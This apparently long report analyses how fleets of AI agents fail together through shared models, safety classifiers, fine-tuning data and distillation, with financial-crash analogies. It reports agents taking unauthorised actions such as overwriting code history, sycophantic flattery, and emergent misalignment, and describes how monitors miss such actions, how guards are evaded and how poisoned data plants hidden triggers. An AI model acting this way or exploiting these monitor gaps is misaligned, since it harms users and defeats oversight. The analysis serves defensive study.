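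How the provider divides traffic also matters. If it sends a random 10% of requests to the new version, nearly every agent that makes 50 calls per task will use that version at least once. Assigning whole customers or whole tasks to one version keeps 90% of them away from any fault in the new one and makes the two groups easier to compare.

### Why quiet degradation can do more harm than an outage

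A slight decline in a model gives operators no clear signal, as an outage would, so people keep using the results. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant told to recommend non-stop flights first. After an unannounced update, it occasionally ignores this instruction, and its owner notices weeks later, when customer satisfaction starts to fall.

Suppose a fleet completes 10,000 tasks a day. A three-hour outage delays about 1,250 of them. A fault that spoils an extra 1% of tasks for 30 days, roughly as long as Anthropic's routing error lasted, produces 3,000 bad results. The operator can rerun the delayed tasks the same day, but it may have to recheck all 300,000 tasks from those 30 days to find the bad results. By then the fleet will have issued some of the refunds, and other agents may have built on the faulty code.

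People who work alongside an agent can notice some drops in quality. During Claude Code's decline in early 2026, a senior AI executive at AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026). A Reddit commenter quoted by InfoQ warned that automated workflows are more exposed, because an interactive user can see the quality drop and correct course. Monitoring that checks only for errors and slow responses won't detect the drop. *AI Assurance* recommends running a fixed set of test prompts continuously and raising an alarm when quality scores fall below a threshold.

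## Shared safety classifiers and moderation layers

A safety classifier can stop an agent whose model, scaffold and tools all work. Many deployers rely on the same classifier, so one fault in it can block legitimate work or let harmful actions through at all of them.

### From a score to a block

Classifiers screen the text that enters a model, the text it produces and the tool calls an agent proposes. Microsoft's *Content filtering* documentation for its Azure OpenAI Service covers the first two. The service runs each prompt and answer through a group of classification models, which rate it as safe, low, medium or high for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The deployer's settings determine which ratings lead to a block. A blocked prompt returns an error, and a blocked answer usually comes back empty.

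Other classifiers produce a score and block anything on the wrong side of a threshold. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Codex's Auto-review, in which a separate agent replaces the user in approving actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. An early version approved only actions with a risk score under 80, according to Navigara's *Charley Cunningham*, which reproduces an OpenAI engineer's notes on the code.

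A stricter threshold catches more harmful actions but also blocks more legitimate ones. Claude Code's auto mode manages this trade-off with two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons about whatever the first flagged. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 of its employees' tool calls, adding the second stage cut the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of real unauthorised actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Retraining can shift the balance too. In an experiment described in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), relabelling 19,033 borderline responses as safe halved the guard's false-positive rate but lowered its recall, the share of harmful content it caught, by 17 percentage points.

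Deployers share these filters to different degrees. Azure's default filter applies to most customers, who need special approval to disable it, according to an answer on Microsoft's support site. Claude Code's classifier has a fixed prompt for all users, with three slots where an organisation can add its own trusted systems and rules. Anthropic's documentation says that newer versions start interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode on every plan and cloud provider, so this prompt now covers many more agents than it did in August. Deployers can also send text to a hosted moderation API, which returns scores, or download an open guard model trained for screening. Deployers that download a guard model choose their own threshold and update schedule, but every copy has the same weights.

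### Blocking legitimate work

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released a version of Codex with new instructions for its automatic reviewer. Vaughan (2026), in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, reports that the reviewer then treated ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft, and routine package publishing as a supply-chain attack. OpenAI restored the old instructions four days later and blamed "a prompting regression" in its release notes. Vaughan does not say how many users had their work blocked. The fault was in the reviewer's instructions, so switching the coding agent to another model would not have helped.

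Even a small rise in false positives can disrupt agents, because each task involves many screened calls. Let p be the chance that a classifier blocks a legitimate call. If blocks are independent, the chance of at least one false block in a task with 200 screened calls is:

1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰

Suppose a provider changes its threshold and p rises from 0.1% to 1%.

| Per task of 200 screened calls | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
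|---|---|---|
| Average number of false blocks | 0.2 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one | 18% | 87% |
| Chance of three in a row, if blocks are independent | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| Chance of three in a row, if half of the calls right after a block also fail | 5% | 39% |

In a fleet of 1,000 agents that each do one task a day, tasks with a false block would jump from about 181 to about 866 on the day of the change. Every other deployer using the classifier would see a similar jump on the same day.

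The last two rows matter because a single block rarely ends a task. A blocked Claude Code agent receives a reason and can try something else. In an interactive session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Codex stops the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's documentation. The final row is probably more realistic than the one above it, because an agent that retries a slightly different version of an action will often hit the same block.

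False positives also cluster by subject. *GLiGuard* (2026) found that its guard model flagged harmless uses of words such as "charge" and "punish". A fleet of billing agents could therefore have a much higher false-positive rate than the average for all customers.

Some safeguards suspend accounts as well as blocking requests. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer whose suspicious traffic exceeds a threshold can lose access to models that OpenAI classes as high-risk for cybersecurity. If the customer does not attach an identifier for each user, OpenAI may suspend access for the whole organisation. OpenAI acknowledges that the checks may flag legitimate security work, so false positives in one user's requests could stop all of a deployer's agents that call those models.

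### Missing the same harmful case

When a shared classifier misses something, it raises no error, so the same miss can recur across the fleet until someone notices the damage. A second classifier helps only if it catches what the first one misses.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) found a weakness shared by nine language models acting as safety monitors. In the clearest version of the test, the monitors had to detect a value of the wrong type for the requested field. They averaged 60.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best scored 70%. A 20-line program could make the distinction perfectly. More capable models did not do noticeably better, although a sample of nine could reveal only a large difference. Adding one sentence to the prompt, asking whether the value was of the right kind, raised scores to 99.7% and 100%. The models could do the task, but their shared instructions had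 not told them what to compare. Monitors from three different companies would have had the same gap if they all used the original prompt.

Guard models may share other weaknesses. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that they tended to miss harmful content rather than block safe content, and that they covered some kinds of risk poorly. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) tested a guard for agents' actions and found that 90.3% of its 1,091 errors were misses, and that its error rate was higher on tasks longer than nine steps. Two text-only guards in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) let through all 300 inputs in a format that neither could read, harmful or not, so a third text-only guard would have added nothing.

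However, the 18 guards tested in *TRACE* (2026) struck very different balances between over-blocking and missing harm. Attackers could still weaken many of them by disguising their requests. False alarms may overlap less than misses do. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), several models searched security logs for intrusions, and 350 distinct false alarms each came from only one or two models. Requiring several models to agree could remove many of these false alarms, but it would also discard any real attack that only one model recognised.

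The evidence a monitor reads can matter more than its model family. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested twelve small monitors from four families on payment approvals and found that monitors wrongly approved fraud together when they read the same source. Wrong refusals spread across both sources and families. In this test, a rule requiring approvals based on at least two sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that only counted votes was equally safe but blocked 7.4%.

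Mistaken test labels can make guards' errors appear to overlap more than they do, as they can for AI judges. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that correcting the labels lowered the smaller guard's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%, because many of the examples it had supposedly missed were harmless. If two guards with unrelated weaknesses each had these rates, and both correctly passed the mislabelled examples (about 6.6% of the test's "harmful" items), they would appear to miss 6.7% of the items together. Independence would predict 0.9%, so the guards would look strongly correlated even though nearly all of their joint "misses" were correct decisions.

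### When the filter and the agent share a model family

Claude Code's classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, so one Claude model usually reviews another. If Sonnet 5 is unavailable from the customer's provider, or the customer's policy excludes it, the classifier usually falls back to the model that runs the agent, so the agent and its reviewer have the same weights. The early version of Codex's reviewer had a similar fallback.

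*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar errors as they become more capable, and warned that this could weaken AI oversight of other AI systems. This finding is about models in general, so it doesn't show how much worse a reviewer from the agent's own model family would be than one from another family.

Anthropic's tests provide some more direct evidence. The classifier missed 17% of 52 actions that Claude had really attempted without proper authorisation, but only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The higher rate on real actions could mean that the classifier shares Claude's misjudgments, but the two sets contained different kinds of action. The 17% figure is also based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic did not report results for another company's model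 on the same actions.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not authorised it to overwrite the project's history. The agent may have made the same mistake when it proposed the action.

Giving the classifier different information from what the agent sees can reduce this overlap. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and tool results before the classifier reviews an action, so a web page that misleads the agent doesn't directly mislead the classifier. Removing them also improved the classifier's results on the unauthorised actions. But the classifier then cannot tell whether the agent found a job number in a database or made it up.

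### When the filter goes down

If a filter stops responding, the software around it can block everything the filter would have checked (fail closed) or let it all through (fail open), and a single product can do both.

| Check | What happens without a verdict |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, review of an action | The action does not run |
| Claude Code, review of a helper agent's final report | The main agent receives the report with a note to verify the work |
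| Codex Auto-review, early version | The action does not run |
| Azure OpenAI content filter, as of October 2024 | The request completes without filtering |

Agents can continue some work when a classifier fails closed. According to Anthropic's *Error reference*, they can still read files, search and edit inside the project while the classifier is unavailable. An agent could finish writing a correction but be unable to run a command that needs review. The effect on a fleet resembles a partial provider outage, and operators will probably notice it quickly.

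Failing open is less obvious. Azure's response includes an error code showing that the filter did not run, but the scaffold has to check for it. If it doesn't, the agents continue normally, and every deployer affected by the outage loses the same protection at once.

Whether failing open or failing closed is safer depends on what the agents are doing. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 screened calls an hour and one of them would cause harm. During a one-hour screening outage, failing closed would block 9,999 legitimate calls to prevent the harmful one. But if a malicious web page had led 500 agents to attempt the same harmful action, failing open would let all 500 attempts through. OpenAI advises deployers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to fail closed when review is unavailable.

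### CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

Two failures of conventional security products show how an update can disrupt the systems they protect. CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of attack and receives frequent data files with new detection rules. In February 2024, the company introduced a type of rule that expected 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the tests and the first few rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to read it.

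On 19 July, a new rule required the 21st input. CrowdStrike's validation program approved the rule because it also assumed there would be 21 inputs. Falcon then tried to read a value beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed. The update was live for 78 minutes and crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows installations were back online. Machines running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and were unaffected, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*.

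Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025. Its bot-detection system uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to be automated. The model depends on a file of features that Cloudflare refreshes every few minutes to respond to new attacks. Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions, which filled the file with duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200.

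The same file caused different failures in two versions of Cloudflare's software. The newer version returned errors, so visitors could not reach the sites. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots also blocked many legitimate visitors. Customers on the older version who did not use the score in their rules noticed nothing. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

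Providers of AI filters also have to respond quickly to new threats, and a hurried update can reach all their users before anyone detects a fault. Testing can miss the fault if the test contains the same mistake, as CrowdStrike's validator did. CrowdStrike now releases its threat updates to small groups first and lets customers choose when and where to install them. The same precautions could limit the damage from a faulty AI filter update.

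A faulty hosted AI filter would probably cause a different kind of damage than CrowdStrike's Falcon did. Falcon runs partly in the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. A hosted filter cannot do this, and its provider can restore an earlier version on its own servers. Cloudflare's older software is a closer parallel, because it kept running but produced wrong scores. AI filters are also harder to test. CrowdStrike can check that no rule uses more inputs than the software supplies, but no comparable check can show that a reviewer's new instructions will work for every action an agent might propose.

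### The case for sharing a filter

A central filter can justify testing that few deployers could afford. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to spend two weeks testing auto mode's classifier with synthetic attacks. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the test attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were harsher than ordinary use, so these rates don't apply to normal traffic, but every user of the shared classifier could benefit from the improvement.

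A provider can also correct a shared monitor quickly. If it found the gap described in *The Oversight Gap*, it could add the missing sentence to the monitor's instructions once, and deployers would not have to correct their own copies.

Deployers can keep these benefits and add a check that fails in different ways. In Zanolini's test, adding a rule engine, a conventional program that compares fields, made it possible to approve correct payments and reject fraudulent ones under every attack measured. No decision rule using only the twelve language-model monitors could do this. Claude Code users can also write deny rules, which block matching commands in every permission mode. A deny rule for a particular database-deletion command would block that command even if the shared classifier approved it.

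## Common fine-tuning data and distillation

Two models with different weights can have the same flaw because both learned it from their fine-tuning data. After a model's main training, developers fine-tune it on sample answers to imitate or judgments about which of two answers is better. Each example adjusts the weights slightly to make the desired kind of response more likely. Models fine-tuned on the same examples can therefore come to behave alike in similar cases, even if their weights remain very different.

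Suppose a public collection of customer-service conversations treats a courier's "delivered" scan as proof that the customer has the parcel. One company fine-tunes a Llama model on this collection, and another fine-tunes a Qwen model on it. Both companies' agents may then refuse refunds for stolen parcels. If they do, a shop that has the two agents vote on each claim would still get the wrong answer.

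### How models come to share training data

The simplest way for agents to share fine-tuning data is for their developers to download the same public dataset. Researchers often use Alpaca, a collection of instructions with sample answers, and UltraFeedback, a set of AI-generated judgments about answers. It is unknown how many commercial agents share such a dataset, partly because many companies keep their fine-tuning data secret.

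Developers also often start from the same model. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. A derivative may have different weights from its parent, but it can keep many of the parent's flaws.

Companies can also have similar preference data without sharing a dataset. OpenAI's reward for thumbs-up ratings probably helped make GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025, as described earlier. If several companies reward answers that please users, all their models could learn to flatter. Giving raters similar instructions, or using the same AI judge, could have a similar effect. Little is publicly known about how much companies' preference data overlap.

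In distillation, a developer sends questions to a stronger model (the teacher), keeps the useful answers and trains another model (the student) to imitate them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents on the practice. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for a Qwen model. In another, the university and the delivery company Meituan trained a smaller model to coordinate AI agents, using plans from GPT-4o. If those plans had a recurring mistake, such as never checking a helper agent's result, the smaller model could learn it.

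### The accusations against six Chinese companies

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, often by getting around US companies' access restrictions. The table shows which model families each company allegedly used as teachers.

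| Company | Alleged teachers |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok |
| Moonshot AI | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT |
| MiniMax | Claude, Gemini |
| StepFun | Claude, GPT |
| Z.AI | Claude, GPT |

If the allegations are correct, all six companies used Claude, so an operator that mixes their models may get less variety than it expects. But the companies used different versions of Claude for different skills, and the advisory does not measure how similar the resulting models are. It also mistakenly lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, although both came out later.

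According to Lawfare, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with Claude from 24,000 fraudulent accounts linked to Chinese labs. Distillation is also common in legitimate work, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, so models from other countries may share teacher models too.

In November, Reuters reported that when US officials raised the issue at talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kyle Chan likewise argued in written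 testimony to a US House committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent. This dispute is about how much distillation adds to a model's ability, but a student model can pick up its teacher's faults even if most of its ability comes from other work.

The advisory recommends that US companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. This could create a common cause of failure if several distillers trained on the same altered answers, because their models could all learn the same errors. Those errors could then reach agents anywhere that run on the distillers' downloadable models.

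### The prediction-market experiment

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested how much a group of agents gains from having more members. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B traded on 50 two-answer questions, with three rounds of trading per question. In each round, an agent saw the current prices, chose an answer and stated its confidence, then bet if its confidence was higher than the price. The market favoured the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent working alone. That difference is within the margin of error, but the market clearly gained little from having ten traders.

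Agents in a market can influence one another through prices, so the researchers also ran agents separately on four models. Errors from two runs of the same model had an average correlation of 0.679, ranging from 0.588 for Llama to 0.833 for Mistral. The average between different models was 0.396.

A formula from survey sampling converts these correlations into an effective number of independent forecasters. If N errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, their average has this variance:

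σ² × [1 + (N − 1)r] / N

The average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

n = N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

With ten agents and r = 0.679, the denominator is 1 + 9 × 0.679 = 7.111, so the ten agents are equivalent to n = 1.41 independent ones. With the cross-model correlation of 0.396, ten agents would be equivalent to 2.19. As N grows, n approaches 1/r, so even a million copies with r = 0.679 would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent agents. In the market, Begin and colleagues found that the effective number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 as they raised the number of agents from 5 to 40.

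The formula describes how much an average varies, not how often it is right. If every agent repeats the same myth, averaging their answers won't correct it. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, so the correlations may be higher than on ordinary tasks.

### Does preference training cause the correlation?

Begin and colleagues then compared models before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers so that it becomes more likely to give the preferred one, while a penalty keeps the model close to its earlier version. The table shows the correlation between the errors of two copies of the same model.

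| Model | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned at Princeton | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Tulu 3 8B, from the research institute AllenAI | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.47 | 0.75 |

The Tulu results are more convincing than the Princeton results. Before DPO, the Princeton model was right only 54.3% of the time, and guessing would give 50%, so its low initial correlation may partly reflect guessing.

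The experiment provides good evidence that preference training makes copies of one model fail together more often. But it doesn't show that preference training makes different models more alike, because each comparison is between copies of the same model. Copies can become more correlated just by becoming more consistent. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of error on half the questions and an 80% chance on the other half. The correlation between two copies' errors is 0.36. If training changes those chances to 5% and 95%, the correlation rises to 0.81, although the model still gets half the questions wrong on average and still does worse on the same half.

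The researchers also raised the correlation without any training, from 0.54 to 0.85, by lowering Llama's temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, which makes its answers less random. Giving ten Llama agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A flaw in fine-tuning data can affect tasks that have little to do with the data. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on conversations in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment.

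Developers rarely train on flawed data alone, so Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. The benign data mostly hid the problem from ordinary tests. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. But when a system prompt asked for the answer in the form of a Python string, as in a coding task, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% with only 20% insecure code.

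Later training on good data did not fully remove the flaw either. The researchers trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful, harmless conversations. The models could pass the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers to prompts with coding cues.

Such a cue could trigger a hidden flaw in every agent in a fleet at once. If a scaffold update asked every agent to format its answers as Python strings, misaligned answers could appear across the fleet that day, even though neither the weights nor the tasks had changed. Dubiński and colleagues found the hidden misalignment in models from different companies (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1) after training each on the same mixtures with insecure code. They report average rates, which don't show how often two of these models would fail on the same question.

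Other researchers have not consistently reproduced emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and severity increased with model size. Stopping training early avoided it in most cases while keeping over 90% of the improvement on the intended task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on thirteen datasets and also found large differences between models, but no clear link to size. A mixed fleet trained on one flawed dataset might therefore have only a few misaligned models.

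The form of the training data also affects misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that misalignment fell significantly when researchers changed the training examples from requests for advice to coding tasks, or the reverse. A correction derived from insecure-code training also worsened a model trained on medical data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost immediately, but mainly because the answers differed in length. When the lengths were matched, models could become misaligned again.

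Models fine-tuned on different datasets can fail in the same way, so a shared failure doesn't prove that they had the same training data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) fine-tuned models on separate medical, finance and sports datasets, and the models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively.

### Traits hidden in harmless data

A student model can even learn a trait that people can't see in the training data. In the original experiments on subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love an animal, such as owls, then had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed any output that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student often came to prefer the same animal.

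How strongly a student picks up its teacher's hidden traits depends heavily on how the developer trains it. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. The student named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time when they adjusted all its weights, but 87% of the time when they trained only the smallest possible low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small add-on that leaves the original weights fixed. Adapters are popular because they are cheap to train, so many companies could be using a method that passes on hidden traits more strongly.

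*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argued that the effect depends on adapters and peaks at an intermediate adapter size. Feng and colleagues found no such peak once they tuned each size's learning rate separately, which controls how much each example changes the student. They also found that full fine-tuning can transfer the trait but needs far more data.

Nief and colleagues also found that the trait often depends on the system prompt, which matters more for fleets. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. With one adapter size, the student's answers mentioned wolves 97.9% of the time under that prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. Two deployers with different system prompts could therefore see very different behaviour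 from identical weights.

Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student needed to share a starting model for subliminal learning to occur. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small models whose training history is public. They trained many students with different settings and counted how often a student preferred the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than did every control student, trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

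| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in preference among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer can therefore occur without a shared starting model, but it is usually much weaker. All rows except the last come from Pythia models with 160 million weights, far smaller than most models companies use for agents. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found the effect in models that process images.

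These results suggest that hidden traits would pass more easily among the many derivatives of Qwen than from Claude to a Chinese company's model. If a developer used one Qwen derivative to write training data for others, an unnoticed trait could spread through the family. Between unrelated models, traits probably spread more through the visible content of the answers.

Ordinary text can also carry a bias between unrelated models. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes earlier work in which a dataset of short answers passed biases across model families, and none of the defences tested could reliably detect them. Later work found that the text still contains subtle traces of the bias, which people and AI judges can often identify by reading it. Some researchers attribute the transfer between model families to these traces, and the results of Feng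 and colleagues are consistent with that.

A developer can introduce a bias by choosing which existing examples to keep. Logit-linear selection starts with pairs of answers from a preference dataset. It measures how much an instruction such as "you love cats" raises the relative probability a teacher model gives to the preferred answer in each pair, then keeps the pairs with the largest increases. A student model trained on those pairs can acquire the preference for cats, although nobody has written any new text. A company that uses a biased model to filter a public dataset could therefore pass on the bias to models trained on the filtered version.

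### Poisoned documents

An attacker can add poisoned examples to a public dataset. Researchers have found that planting a hidden trigger in a model takes a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents, even as models and training sets grow. If so, a developer can't rely on a larger dataset for protection. For example, if a dataset of one million documents contains enough poisoned ones to plant a trigger, adding nine million clean documents would cut the poisoned share by 90%, but the model might still learn the trigger.

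The result may not hold for subtler flaws. In the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment under the coding prompt generally increased with the share of insecure code, although for GPT-4o it rose only slightly between 20% and 90%. Each company also filters its data and removes duplicates, so companies that download the same collection may not train on the same poisoned examples.

### Slow spread and slow repair

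Flaws in training data usually spread slowly because companies train and release models on their own schedules. A bad dataset may reach one fleet in March and another in October, and the flaw may have no effect until a particular task or prompt triggers it. But if the trigger is a news event or a new type of fraud, agents from several companies could encounter it on the same day.

Repairs also spread slowly, because correcting a public dataset doesn't fix models already trained on it. If Anthropic fixed a flaw in Claude today, a student model that another company had trained on Claude's answers from last year would still have it. Each developer would have to learn of the problem and retrain its own model. Passing standard tests afterwards wouldn't guarantee that the flaw was gone, as the experiments with benign data show.

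It is hard to tell how much of the correlation between different models comes from shared fine-tuning data. The 0.396 in the prediction-market experiment also includes question difficulty and whatever the models learned in their main training. To separate these, researchers could fine-tune two different base models, A and B, on two datasets, 1 and 2, and compare the correlations between their errors:

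r(A1, B1) − r(A1, B2)

The first term is the correlation when both models learn from dataset 1, and the second is the correlation when B learns from dataset 2 instead. If the datasets are of similar quality, the difference is a rough estimate of how much sharing data adds to the correlation. Swapping the datasets and averaging the results would help cancel out differences in how much each dataset improves the models. Researchers could do this with public models and datasets, but for commercial agents they would need training records that only the developers have.

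## Automated traders acting on common signals

Financial markets provide the best-documented cases of separately built automated systems failing together. Trading firms keep their programs secret, so the programs rarely share code. But many learn from the same price histories, and every trade can change the prices the other programs receive.

### August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the world's most successful hedge funds had record losses. Most used computer models to buy shares they expected to do well and short others, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. A fund that does both in equal amounts should be safe from moves in the market as a whole. The press reported that several of these funds lost between 5% and 30% for the month. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

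The funds' records were secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it bought the previous day's worst-performing shares and shorted the best-performing ones. The strategy's average daily return had fallen from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006, so a fund had to borrow more to keep earning as much. Khandani and Lo estimated that it would have needed positions worth about eight times its investors' money, up from twice in 1998.

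| Date | Strategy without extra borrowing | Strategy at 8:1 | S&P 500 share index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

Based on summed daily returns, a fund that kept its positions at 8:1 leverage lost less than 2% that week, while one that sold everything on Thursday evening lost about 25%.

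The wider market rose on the first two days, so general bad news can't explain the funds' losses. Khandani and Lo think at least one large fund had to close its positions quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases raised the prices of shares they had shorted. Those funds then cut their own positions to limit their risk or satisfy their lenders, which caused further losses. Prices rebounded once the selling stopped.

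The funds held similar positions partly because they had studied the same historical data and found the same patterns. Many also used risk models from the same few vendors, such as MSCI/BARRA, and this shared software may also have contributed. The simulated strategy had shown no comparable losses in August 1998, when a crisis in bond markets brought down the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. By 2007, funds had put far more money into such strategies and were borrowing more to do so, which made them more exposed to one another without any change in their code.

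In a follow-up using records of individual trades, Khandani and Lo (2008) found signs that the selling had begun in July. They also found that market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, seemed to pull back starting on 8 August, which would have made each sale move prices further. This evidence is indirect, and they caution that they may be wrong.

### How one forced sale leads to others

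A simplified example shows how the losses spread. Ten funds each hold $50 million of the same shares, funded by $10 million of their own capital and $40 million of debt. Their lenders limit holdings to five times capital. Selling $50 million of the shares lowers their price by 1%, and smaller sales lower it in proportion.

One fund has to sell everything for an unrelated reason. Its sales lower the price by 1%, so each of the other nine funds loses $0.5 million. Each now has $49.5 million of shares, but with $9.5 million of capital it can hold only $47.5 million. Each therefore has to sell $2 million of shares, and these sales, $18 million in total, lower the price again.

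| Round | Total sales | Fall in price | Capital left at each remaining fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first fund) | $50 million | 1.00% | $9.50 million |
| 2 | $18 million | 0.36% | $9.33 million |
| 3 | $6.2 million | 0.12% | $9.27 million |
| 4 | $2.1 million | 0.04% | $9.25 million |

By the time the loop dies out, the price has fallen by about 1.5% and each remaining fund has lost 7.6% of its capital. For a fund at its limit, the forced sale in each round is:

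(L − 1) × H × d

L is the permitted ratio of holdings to capital, H is the fund's holdings before the fall, and d is the fall in price. A fund with no debt has L = 1 and never has to sell. The number of funds also matters. With 19 other funds instead of nine, the price falls by about 3.4% and each fund loses about 16% of its capital. Every fund in the example obeys its lender's rule, so testing the funds one at a time would not reveal the problem.

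### 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 took minutes instead of days. The US securities and futures regulators, the SEC and CFTC, investigated it jointly, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of their report. Investors were already nervous about European debt that day. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion.

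The mutual fund company's program was set to sell contracts at a rate equal to 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the volume without adding lasting buyers, and the company's program sold faster as volume rose. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same number of contracts had taken the company more than five hours.

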